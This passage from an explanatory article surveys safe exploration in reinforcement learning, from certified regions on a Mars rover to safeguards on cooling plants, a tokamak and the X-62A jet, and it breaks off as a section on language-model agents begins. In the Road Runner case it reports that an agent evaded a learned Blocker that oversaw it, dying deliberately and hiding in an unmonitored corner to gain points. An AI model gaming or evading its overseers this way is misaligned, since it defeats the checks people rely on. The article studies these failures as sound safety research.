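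The method also depends on similar settings having similar scores. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) expresses this as a limit on the *norm* of the unknown function, roughly a measure of how sharply it can vary. Its proofs also require large measurement errors to be rare.

### A worked step on Mars

SafeOpt can jump to any setting it considers safe, but a robot has to travel through every place on the way. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, present a method for this case called CoLSAFE-MDP. Their example is a planetary rover that can measure the ground only where it stands. A new state *s* may join the certified region only if some state *s′* already in the region satisfies

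$$\ell(s')-L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert\ \ge\ h .$$

Here ℓ(*s′*) is the lowest plausible safety score at *s′*, *h* is the lowest acceptable score, and *L* is the most the score can change per unit of distance. The rover must also be able to reach the new state from the region in one move and have a certified way back. The need for a way back excludes a hollow with a gentle floor that the rover could enter but not leave.

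In a simulation using real Martian terrain data, Murali and colleagues counted any slope steeper than 29 degrees (a gradient of 0.554) as unsafe. The safety score is the negative of the gradient, so the rule admits a new spot if the steepest plausible gradient at *s′* plus *L* times the distance is at most 0.554.

Suppose the readings near the rover average 0.35. Part of the margin of error comes from measurement noise and shrinks as readings accumulate. The rest comes from differences in the ground within the area the rover averages over, and it never shrinks. The table applies the paper's formula and settings, with *L* = 0.08 and an averaging radius of 1, to a spot one unit away.

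| Readings nearby | Margin of error | Steepest plausible gradient here | Steepest plausible gradient one unit away | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.189 | 0.539 | 0.619 | Refused |
| 25 | 0.121 | 0.471 | 0.551 | Admitted |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.451 | 0.531 | Admitted |

A spot two units away would fail even after 100 readings, with a total of 0.611. The rover has to drive to the newly admitted spot and measure there before it can go further. It measures at the points on the region's edge where the safety score is most uncertain. Once the uncertainty is low enough throughout the region, the rover stops exploring and collects reward there.

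Murali and colleagues prove that, with these settings, the rover has at least a 95 percent chance of never entering an unsafe state. They assume that the rover starts in a safe area, that it can predict exactly where each move will take it, and that its value for *L* is correct.

If *L* is too small, the guarantee fails. Suppose the true gradient under the rover is 0.40, and a crater rim raises it by 0.2 over the next unit of distance. After 25 readings averaging 0.35, the rule admits the next spot even though its true gradient is 0.60. If engineers set *L* too large, the rover may never leave its starting area. With *L* = 0.15, the total for the next spot could not fall below 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.65, however many readings the rover took. Engineers have to choose *L* before the rover has seen most of the terrain.

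CoLSAFE-MDP's main advantage is speed. The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows as the cube of the number of readings. CoLSAFE-MDP uses a weighted average of nearby readings, so each update takes the same time. On the Mars data, its exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier Gaussian-process method. It had no violations, while the earlier method had one.

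Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many states as the earlier method, 1,979 against 674. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the map has only 1,600 cells and the earlier method stops expanding its region once its best policy requires no new territory. CoLSAFE-MDP also needs more measurements, and on a real rover those would matter more than the computing time it saves in simulation.

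### When the machine's own movements are uncertain

The rover knows where each move will take it, but many machines have to learn this too. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent learn a model of its own movements that includes how uncertain each prediction is. The agent plans optimistically about movements it does not yet understand, which draws it towards informative actions, but pessimistically about the safety limits.

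Suppose the brakes of the cart from the earlier examples slow it at somewhere between 1.5 and 2 m/s², but the exact rate is unknown. When moving at 2 m/s, the cart then has to start braking 1.33 m from the wall. If testing the brakes far from the wall narrows the range to between 1.8 and 2 m/s², the cart can wait until it is 1.11 m away, which gives it another 0.22 m of usable track.

ActSafe provably stays safe throughout learning and reaches a nearly optimal policy in finite time, provided that the movements and the safety limits are sufficiently regular. A practical version that learns from camera images stayed safe while learning in simulated benchmark tasks.

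Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to safety filters. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats three steps:

1. Train seven neural networks on the data so far to predict the machine's next state. Where the networks disagree, treat their predictions as unreliable.
2. Train a filter entirely inside these predictions. It earns 1 point for each step on which the machine stays both safe and predictable, and loses 100 points if the machine leaves that region.
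3. Train the task policy with the filter in place, partly on the real system, and add the new data to the old.

With more data, more states become predictable, so the next filter can allow more actions. The filter rules out part of the range of actions. For a cart with a force between −1 and 1, it might allow only forces above −0.5 in a mild situation and only those above 0.8 in a dangerous one. A small penalty for strictness helps keep the filter from ruling out more than necessary.

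Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on a cart balancing a pole and on a two-legged walker. The cart had to reach a goal far from anything in its initial data, and it reached the goal with at most one failure per training run. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. On the walker, it earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, but its predictable region grew less than on the cart and its performance stagnated. Eisele and colleagues describe the difficulty of expanding this region in systems with many dimensions as a limitation of the method.

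Dyna-SAuR started with 30,000 steps of earlier data for the cart and 4 million for the walker, collected with a stabilising controller and a partly trained walking policy. For every method, the comparison counts only the failures after this stage. Dyna-SAuR has no formal guarantee, and like SPiDR it cannot detect an error that all its models share.

### A recovery policy on a real robot

Certifying states one by one is hard for a legged robot, which is always close to falling. Engineers can instead let the learning policy act until the robot starts to lose its balance, then hand control to a *recovery policy* that steadies it. This is a kind of fallback policy, but it may stay in control for many steps before the learning policy resumes.

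In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested a learner with a recovery policy on a real four-legged robot at Google. The recovery policy took over when the robot entered a "safety trigger set", for example by sinking too low or tilting too far. An approximate model then predicted the robot's movements, and the learner regained control only when all the predicted states were safe. The learner also lost reward each time it triggered a recovery.

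Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, reports the results of three tasks on the robot:

| Task | Falls while learning | Share of recovery use, start to end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with little energy | 0 | 20% to nearly 0% | 34% more energy-efficient |
| Walking with the feet close together | 0 | Decreased | Feet 40.9% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | 4 | 82.5% to 67.5% | Up to four jumps on two legs, instead of one |

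The robot learned the first two skills from scratch. Two-legged balance needed more training, so the robot had practised it in simulation. Even at the end, the robot used the recovery policy about two-thirds of the time for this skill. After each attempt, it walked back to its starting position, so nobody had to reset it.

Before learning began, the researchers had to train the recovery policy, choose a trigger set based on a theory of which footholds allow a robot to regain its balance, and adjust that set on the real robot while a random policy moved it. They also tuned some of the switching rules by hand. Their theoretical analysis leaves out uncertainty about the environment, so the case for safety rests mainly on these trials.

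### Learning when two policies share control

A recovery policy can disrupt learning. Common algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are designed for data in which the policy being improved chose every action. If a recovery policy chose some of them, the algorithm may credit the learner with a recovery it did not perform. Some methods record the learner's proposed action instead, but PPO may then reinforce an action that the robot never carried out.

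Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, correct this by leaving the recovery steps out of the policy update:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t:\,\text{learner in control}}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)R\Big].$$

*J* is the expected total reward when the two policies share control, and *R* is the total reward of one run. The term ∇ log π(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the change to the learner that would make its action at step *t* more likely. Recovery steps contribute no such term because changing the learner does not change what the recovery policy does in a given state. *R* still includes rewards from the whole run, so training can discourage actions that lead to a long recovery or a fall.

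Importance weighting does not work here if the recovery policy always chooses the same action in a given state, because such a policy has no probability density to divide by.

SafeExplorer also trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only on recoveries that succeeded. This mattered most on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose recovery policy often failed. All ten training runs with SafeExplorer met the researchers' standard for success, compared with at most two of ten for any version without this selective imitation.

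Daneshmand and colleagues worked only in simulation. The table shows the average number of falls over ten training runs for each robot. The last two columns compare SafeExplorer with ordinary PPO, first excluding and then including falls during the recovery policy's training.

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction, recovery training left out | Reduction, recovery training included |
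|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The smaller reductions apply to a team that has to train a recovery policy for a single task. If the team reuses the policy for many tasks, or already has a suitable controller, the benefit gets closer to the larger reductions.

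Constrained learning, which doesn't require training a recovery policy, sometimes led to fewer falls. On Ant, CPO had 838 falls but earned less than half of SafeExplorer's reward. On the Go1, where staying upright was harder, CPO had 37,364 falls, more than ordinary PPO. The training runs would take between 44 and 111 hours on physical robots, and Daneshmand and colleagues do not claim that the method is practical on hardware.

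### When recovery makes things worse

A poor recovery policy can cause more falls than having none. Daneshmand and colleagues showed this on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that falls quickly once it loses its balance. They first collected 200 states in which an unassisted walker had begun to lose its balance and would nearly always fall. They measured each recovery policy's *catch rate*, the share of these states from which it saved the walker. They then trained walkers with the same trigger but different recovery policies.

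| Recovery policy | Falls during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| Catch rate 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Catch rate 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

A rough calculation helps explain the difference. If every recovery had the same chance of success, a policy that caught the walker 97 percent of the time would fail about once in 33 attempts, and one that caught it 72 percent of the time would fail more than once in four. The trigger was strict, so the recovery policy took control often. With a poor recovery policy, the walker kept falling and never learned to walk, whereas a walker with no recovery policy eventually learned to keep its balance.

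The results do not show at what catch rate, between 72 and 97 percent, recovery starts to help. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring the catch rate before training on the task, because it predicted the outcome better than the reward the recovery policy had earned in its own training.

Even the good recovery policy reduced the walker's reward by a quarter. The walker also came to depend on it, and its reward fell from 636 to 260 when the researchers switched recovery off.

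The trigger matters as much as the recovery policy. An earlier trigger measured danger with a distance that barely changed when a walker sank to the ground. With that trigger, walkers using the 97 percent recovery policy still fell between 33,000 and 35,500 times. In tests with the same trigger, 61 percent of falls came in episodes where the recovery policy never took over.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

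A recovery policy helps only with dangers that its designers foresaw. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person instead decides what is unacceptable while watching the agent learn. The person checks every proposed action. If an action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.

Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so engineers use the person's decisions to train a *Blocker*, a neural network that recognises catastrophic actions. When the Blocker performs well on examples it has not seen, it permanently replaces the person. Engineers can set it to block any action that looks even slightly suspicious, but it will then also block some safe ones.

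Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari video games, with a person watching for the first four and a half hours. They chose an event in each game to count as a catastrophe:

- In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. It had no catastrophes and mastered the game.
- In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. It had no catastrophes here either and still played well.
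- In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. The death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent still died.

Road Runner shows how a learning agent can defeat a Blocker. By dying at the right moment, the agent could repeat part of the first level and score more points than it would on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another version, in which it ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for its pursuer. The Blocker did not detect the danger, probably because that position differed from its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

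The Blocker also has to stay in place. After mastering Pong, the agent still attempted a catastrophic action about once in 100 episodes. It had learned to avoid such actions, but it partly lost that learning as training continued without fresh examples. At times its probability of choosing one rose to 0.3.

### How much watching a Blocker needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

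$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The formula implies that a safer agent takes longer to supervise, because it produces fewer examples of danger. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, and the researchers estimate that supervising it would take at least a year.

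Human blocking also works only if the task is slow enough for a person to react and the dangers are ones that someone can prevent at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down and chose only catastrophes of that kind. A person watching a car could block a turn into a wall but might not recognise a mistake that leads to a crash a minute later.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), more recent methods for physical robots still generally depend on an operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. Its approach gives these jobs to a second learning agent, which also decides when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

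### An agent that asks for help

A person has less to do if the agent can recognise when it needs help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues study how often an agent must ask its mentor for help in order to be nearly as safe as the mentor.

In each of *T* rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never sees this chance and learns only from the mentor's answers. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all *T* rounds minus the agent's chance of doing so. The aim is for regret to approach zero as *T* grows, while the agent asks in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

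The agent needs some way to apply an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If *x* and *x′* are two situations and π<sub>m</sub> is the mentor's policy, the assumption is

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi_m(x))-\mu(x,\pi_m(x'))\big|\ \le\ L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe in situation *x*. Like the rover's rule, this limits how quickly danger can change with distance. Here, however, the agent does not need to know *L*.

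This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of those guesses are wrong. With *L* = 1, each wrong guess has an average risk of catastrophe of only 0.000025, but after about 450,000 of them, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

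The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor might brake if the obstacle is closer than *c* metres, and the agent has to learn *c*. The class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension* or a finite *VC dimension*, two measures of how many different patterns its rules can fit. If only the VC dimension is finite, as with the braking rule, the situations must also not be concentrated on a few values chosen to mislead the agent.

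The algorithm asks the mentor at random with a small probability and gives less weight to rules that disagree with the answers, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks before taking an action that the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation, which limits the danger of each mistake.

With this algorithm, the regret approaches zero as *T* grows. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the expected number of questions grows no faster than

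$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)},$$

where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. The share of rounds with a question therefore approaches zero, but possibly very slowly. The table shows how much longer the agent would have to run before this bound on the share fell by half, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

| Measurements per situation | Growth of questions | Increase in rounds to halve the share |
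|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T*^(5/6) | 64 times |
| 2 | *T*^(9/10) | 1,024 times |
| 10 | *T*^(41/42) | 4.4 trillion times |

These are upper limits, and an agent may need to ask fewer questions in practice. But for a robot with dozens of sensor readings, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will soon stop needing the mentor.

The agent can also be only about as safe as its mentor, who must be available whenever it asks for help. The theorem compares the two in the same sequence of situations, so regret does not count the agent's mistake of getting into a dangerous situation. If a robot drives onto thin ice and then does what the mentor would do there, its regret is zero, even though the mentor would have stayed on the shore. Plaut and colleagues left open whether regret and the number of questions can be similarly limited when an agent's actions permanently change what happens next. The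 later paper that describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem addresses that case.

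## The work behind deployed systems: cooling plants, fusion reactors and aircraft

Most of the methods described so far have run only in simulation or in short trials on small robots. Engineers have also put learned policies in charge of cooling plants, an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland and a fighter jet in California. They kept conventional safeguards in each case, but divided the work between the policy and the safeguards differently. A cooling plant changes over minutes and tolerates small mistakes, so its agent could learn on the real equipment. People have much less time to step in when a policy controls a plasma or a fighter jet.

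### From advice to control in Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its sister company DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for the cooling systems of Google's data centres. Human operators checked each recommendation and carried it out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some better practices from the program, such as spreading the load over more equipment. But they found that following its advice took too much effort, and asked whether it could make the changes itself. By August 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

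Every five minutes, the program reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. An action then has to pass several checks:

1. The program discards actions if it has little confidence in their results.
2. It compares the best remaining actions with a list of safety constraints that the operators wrote.
3. The data centre's own control system checks the instructions again, against a separate set of constraints, before carrying them out.

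Operators can end AI control at any time, and control then returns to the conventional rules. Gasparik and colleagues list these among eight safety mechanisms. The engineers also accepted smaller energy savings to keep the program within a narrower operating range than they might have.

The program improved energy efficiency by 12 percent at first and by about 30 percent after nine months. Both figures are relative to the period before AI control, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of the gain.

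Researchers disagree about whether the cooling controller in Google's data centres used reinforcement learning, though the safeguards would be the same either way. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data centres as a confirmed case, because the controller may have been a form of predictive control.

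### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, another Google team (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) let a program experiment on a working server floor to model how fans and water valves affect air temperature and pressure. For three hours, the program changed each fan speed and valve opening by a small random amount every 30 seconds. It kept the settings within the range that past data suggested was safe, and limited each change to a fixed maximum because large jumps can wear out the hardware.

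The team also trained a model on a week of records from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration provided. In comparable conditions, cooling the floor with this model cost between 3 and 12 percent more than with the model trained on the exploration data. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about the effects of changing a setting. These percentages are rough because each model controlled the floor for only about a day.

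Setting up the cooling of a new server floor by conventional methods typically takes weeks. In this case, a little deliberate exploration within strict limits saved work. The program kept updating its model while in control, but only from measurements the model had predicted badly.

### Learning on the job in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues describe the preparation in the most detail. With Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, they applied their algorithm, BCOOLER, to the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the agent had to learn from the working equipment.

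The agent controlled 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps in use. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Every five minutes, it chose an action as follows:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all 59 action constraints.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict the energy use and the 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes.
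3. Discard a combination if the average prediction plus the networks' disagreement exceeds a limit. The disagreement is the standard deviation of their predictions.
4. Usually, choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement. In 5 percent of cases, explore by choosing at random, favouring combinations that look promising but uncertain.

Like SafeOpt, the agent used a pessimistic estimate to judge safety, so it explored only actions it expected to be acceptable. It made 288 decisions a day, about 14 of them exploratory, and the engineers retrained the networks daily on the new data.

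The building's conventional controller was both the baseline and the fallback policy. It ran the plant until an operator flipped a switch to allow AI control. It took over again automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the permitted amount or found no acceptable action. Staff on either side could also end AI control manually, after which someone at Trane had to flip the switch again to restore it. The building management system also checked each action and could change it.

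### Where the engineers' time went

Much of the work went into writing down what the building managers already knew. They could easily tell whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to express all such situations as formulas. Some of their constraints contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action. In other cases, the engineers noticed that the conventional controller was doing things they had forbidden the agent to do. They worked with Trane to resolve these conflicts and relaxed some of the constraints.

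The data also needed repair. Some sensors gave impossible readings or stuck at one value, and others reported in different units from those used in the constraints. The engineers selected 50 of the 176 available measurements. They kept a checklist of the faults at the first site, which made the work at the second site much quicker.

Early versions of the networks also ignored the agent's actions. Many settings had rarely changed under the conventional controller, so a network could predict that controller's records well without learning what those settings did. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this. Working with cooling experts, the engineers wrote tests for a few dozen relationships that the networks should have learned, such as that two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs little cooling. The average score on these tests became the main factor in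 deciding whether to deploy a new version. The team eventually trained only on data from when BCOOLER was in control, although it had about ten times as much data from the conventional controller.

The engineers wrote rules by hand to decide how many chillers to run, rather than letting the agent learn this, because a chiller must not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. The paper has 36 authors, nine of them at Trane, which gives a rough idea of how many people the work on two buildings required.

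BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each changeover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. It stayed within the measurement constraints about as often as the conventional controller, which also broke some of them. These savings are smaller than Google's, but the comparison is much fairer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts the two trials as live reinforcement learning, but as field experiments rather than a lasting, widespread rollout.

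### Training a plasma controller in simulation

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), a research machine in Lausanne, has 19 adjustable magnetic coils. Its controller sets their voltages 10,000 times a second, much too fast for a person to approve or block an action. A talk on the project at an International Atomic Energy Agency conference described training on the hardware as impractical.

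Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, therefore trained their policies entirely in simulation. They ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days. On a single copy, that would have taken between 14 and 41 years. They prepared the policies for the real machine in several ways:

- They used domain randomization for properties of the plasma that nobody can measure or control exactly, such as its electrical resistance. Past experiments supplied the ranges.
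- They added the delays, noise and voltage errors of TCV's sensors and power supplies to the simulator.
- They ended a simulated run, with a large penalty, if the plasma entered a condition that the simulator was known to model badly. They did the same if it exceeded an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil.

Degrave and colleagues use penalties and end episodes early to keep a policy out of conditions that the simulator models badly, a technique they call *learned-region avoidance*. It has the same purpose as SPiDR's penalty for disagreement between simulators, but relies on experts to identify where the simulator is wrong. It can therefore cover errors that every copy of the simulator shares, if someone knows about them.

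The researchers used the same technique to handle a fault in TCV's power supplies. When the current in a coil reversed direction and the controller commanded too little voltage, the supply could get stuck at zero current. They marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the policy learned to apply more voltage during a reversal.

### What protected the real tokamak

A conventional controller still created the plasma and held it steady at the start of each experiment. In the first demonstration, the learned policy took over after 0.087 seconds and controlled the plasma for about a second, changing its current, shape and position. The typical error in the plasma's outline was 0.75 cm, within the target of 2 cm. In another experiment, a policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

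The policies did not explore or learn on the machine. Before each deployment, the engineers removed the randomness the policy had used to explore, fixed its network weights and tested that the compiled program always responded in time. They considered using TCV data for further training, but doubted that past experiments were varied enough, especially for plasma shapes nobody had tried.

Training penalties discouraged the policies from causing *disruptions*, sudden losses of plasma control that can damage a tokamak. The penalties could not guarantee that no disruptions would occur. Degrave and colleagues advise that any tokamak unable to withstand certain disruptions should have a separate protection system during such experiments. This could be a simpler fallback controller or an interlock, an automatic device that stops dangerous operation.

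The project had 31 authors at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, and it relied on a simulator that one of them, Francesco Carpanese, had described in a doctoral thesis. After that work, a new plasma shape mainly required a revised reward and another training run. With conventional methods, engineers would have needed to redesign and retune several controllers that work together.

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) lists limited accuracy, persistent small errors and long training times as weaknesses of the approach, and reports new experiments on TCV with improved policies. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies simulator training to an American tokamak. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (August 2026) reports TCV experiments with a different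 neural-network controller and describes its routine use as future work.

### Teaching an AI to fly a fighter jet

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft and test flight software. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used the aircraft in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to test whether AI agents could fly in close combat.

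The agents learned through "billions" of simulations, according to programme manager Ryan Hefron. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that they consistently beat human pilots there, but that the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added structural limits before the agents flew the real aircraft.

Live testing began in December 2022, when agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* reports that the agents came from four companies. The aircraft was real, but its opponents were simulated, so it could not collide with them. SpaceWar quotes Hefron as saying that the flights revealed some differences from the simulations but no major problems.

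In 2023, the agents flew against F-16s with human pilots, starting with defensive manoeuvres and then moving on to nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second.

Pilots also found faults that the simulations had missed. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, reports that early agents approached too aggressively when preparing to fire the gun. The pilots suggested limiting closing speed based on distance, and the engineers added this limit to training.

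Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or about 5,000 lines per flight. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reports 21 flights before the dogfights began, so the total may have been higher. The first dogfights took place less than a year after the first agents were installed, though the programme had been running since about 2020.

### The limits around the pilot and the program

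The X-62A already had "safety trips" that monitored more than 200 limits before anyone installed an AI agent. Engineers had proved these trips in the late 1990s, and according to The Air Current, the Air Force left them unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the AI independently, but never had to during the dogfights.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a formation flight under neural-network control, requires the team to remove further hazards by planning and simulating every scenario before flying it. Minimum and maximum altitudes keep the aircraft clear of the ground, and a safety pilot must be ready throughout the flight to take control.

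*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that engineers tested on the X-62A in September 2024. As the aircraft approaches a boundary, the filter gradually mixes the pilot's commands with a safe turn. Over five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to exceed altitude and acceleration limits and to leave a permitted area. The filter passed all 14 tests, although the measured acceleration briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. These flights tested the filter with a human pilot, and an AI agent might make different mistakes.

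Work on the aircraft has since sped up. In February 2026, The Aviationist quoted Lockheed Martin as saying its engineers could test updates to a missile-evasion agent within hours and load them in the field. Later that year, an agent used a real infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). A parallel project tested stricter software limits on AI agents. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that the teams completed both projects in about three months.

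In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising. One aim is to test such agents on a larger scale. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had argued that the single X-62A was too expensive and slow for the Air Force's plan to buy more than 1,000 autonomous combat aircraft, and that training agents for ACE could take years.

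Published accounts of the X-62A describe engineers changing the agents through software updates, sometimes after take-off, and do not describe agents learning from their own experience in flight.

### How the three projects divided the work

The table compares the two Trane buildings, TCV and the X-62A's dogfighting programme.

| | Cooling plants | TCV tokamak | X-62A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards dealt with in training | Few, because the agent learned on the real plant | Operating limits and conditions the simulator modelled badly | Structural limits and, after early flights, excessive closing speed |
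| Hazards caught at run time | Forbidden settings and predicted violations | Few by the learned policy's own design; separate protection advised where disruptions are intolerable | Breaches of more than 200 flight limits |
| Work left to people | Writing constraints, watching results, ending AI control | Setting goals, identifying simulator errors, preparing each experiment | Planning flights, revising software, taking over in the air |
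| Learning in service | Daily retraining | None | Updates by engineers |

The time available for a decision explains much of this division. The cooling agent had five minutes between actions, three million times as long as the plasma controller had, so people could examine its decisions and correct the constraints while it worked. At TCV, they had to put their knowledge into the simulator and the reward beforehand. A safety pilot can take over an aircraft, but may have only a second to do so when another jet is 2,000 feet away.

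All three projects also started with a working conventional system. The cooling plants could return to their old controller, TCV needed a conventional controller to create the plasma, and the X-62A had decades-old safety trips. An engineering team without such a system would have to build one first, and the published timescales don't include that work.

In both the aircraft and cooling-plant projects, people discovered some of the necessary rules only by watching the policy act, so preparation includes a period of close supervision even after extensive simulation. The trials also do not show that serious failures are rare. If an unchanged agent had flown 21 times without a pilot needing to take over, the formula for failure-free trials would rule out only takeover rates above about 13 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence. The X-62A's software kept changing, so that limit does not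 apply to the version that flew last.

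## Language-model agents: closed training environments and limited permissions

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train agents that act entirely on computers. They can connect a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to a computer that runs the commands the model writes. The model reads the output of each command before writing the next. In training, the agent attempts a task such as fixing a bug, and a grader scores the result, for example by running the software's tests. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

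*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms for robots and for agents built on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The agent observes the user's request, descriptions of its tools and whatever the tools return. Its actions are calls to those tools, which let it run commands, edit files and send requests to other computers. It explores because it picks each step partly at random. A hundred attempts to fix one bug may therefore contain a hundred different series of commands, a few of which may delete the wrong file or contact the wrong server.

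### Reversible and irreversible actions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grades the harm its coding agent does on a scale from 0 to 10, based largely on whether people can reverse the damage and how far it spreads. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), overwriting a scratch file in the agent's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

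| Action | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | It changes nothing |
| Editing a project file under version control | Yes, by restoring the earlier version |
| Deleting files or records that other people use | Only if a copy exists elsewhere |
| Sending data to an outside computer | No, because the recipient may keep it |

Running a command has no row of its own because a command can do any of these things.

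### Closed training environments

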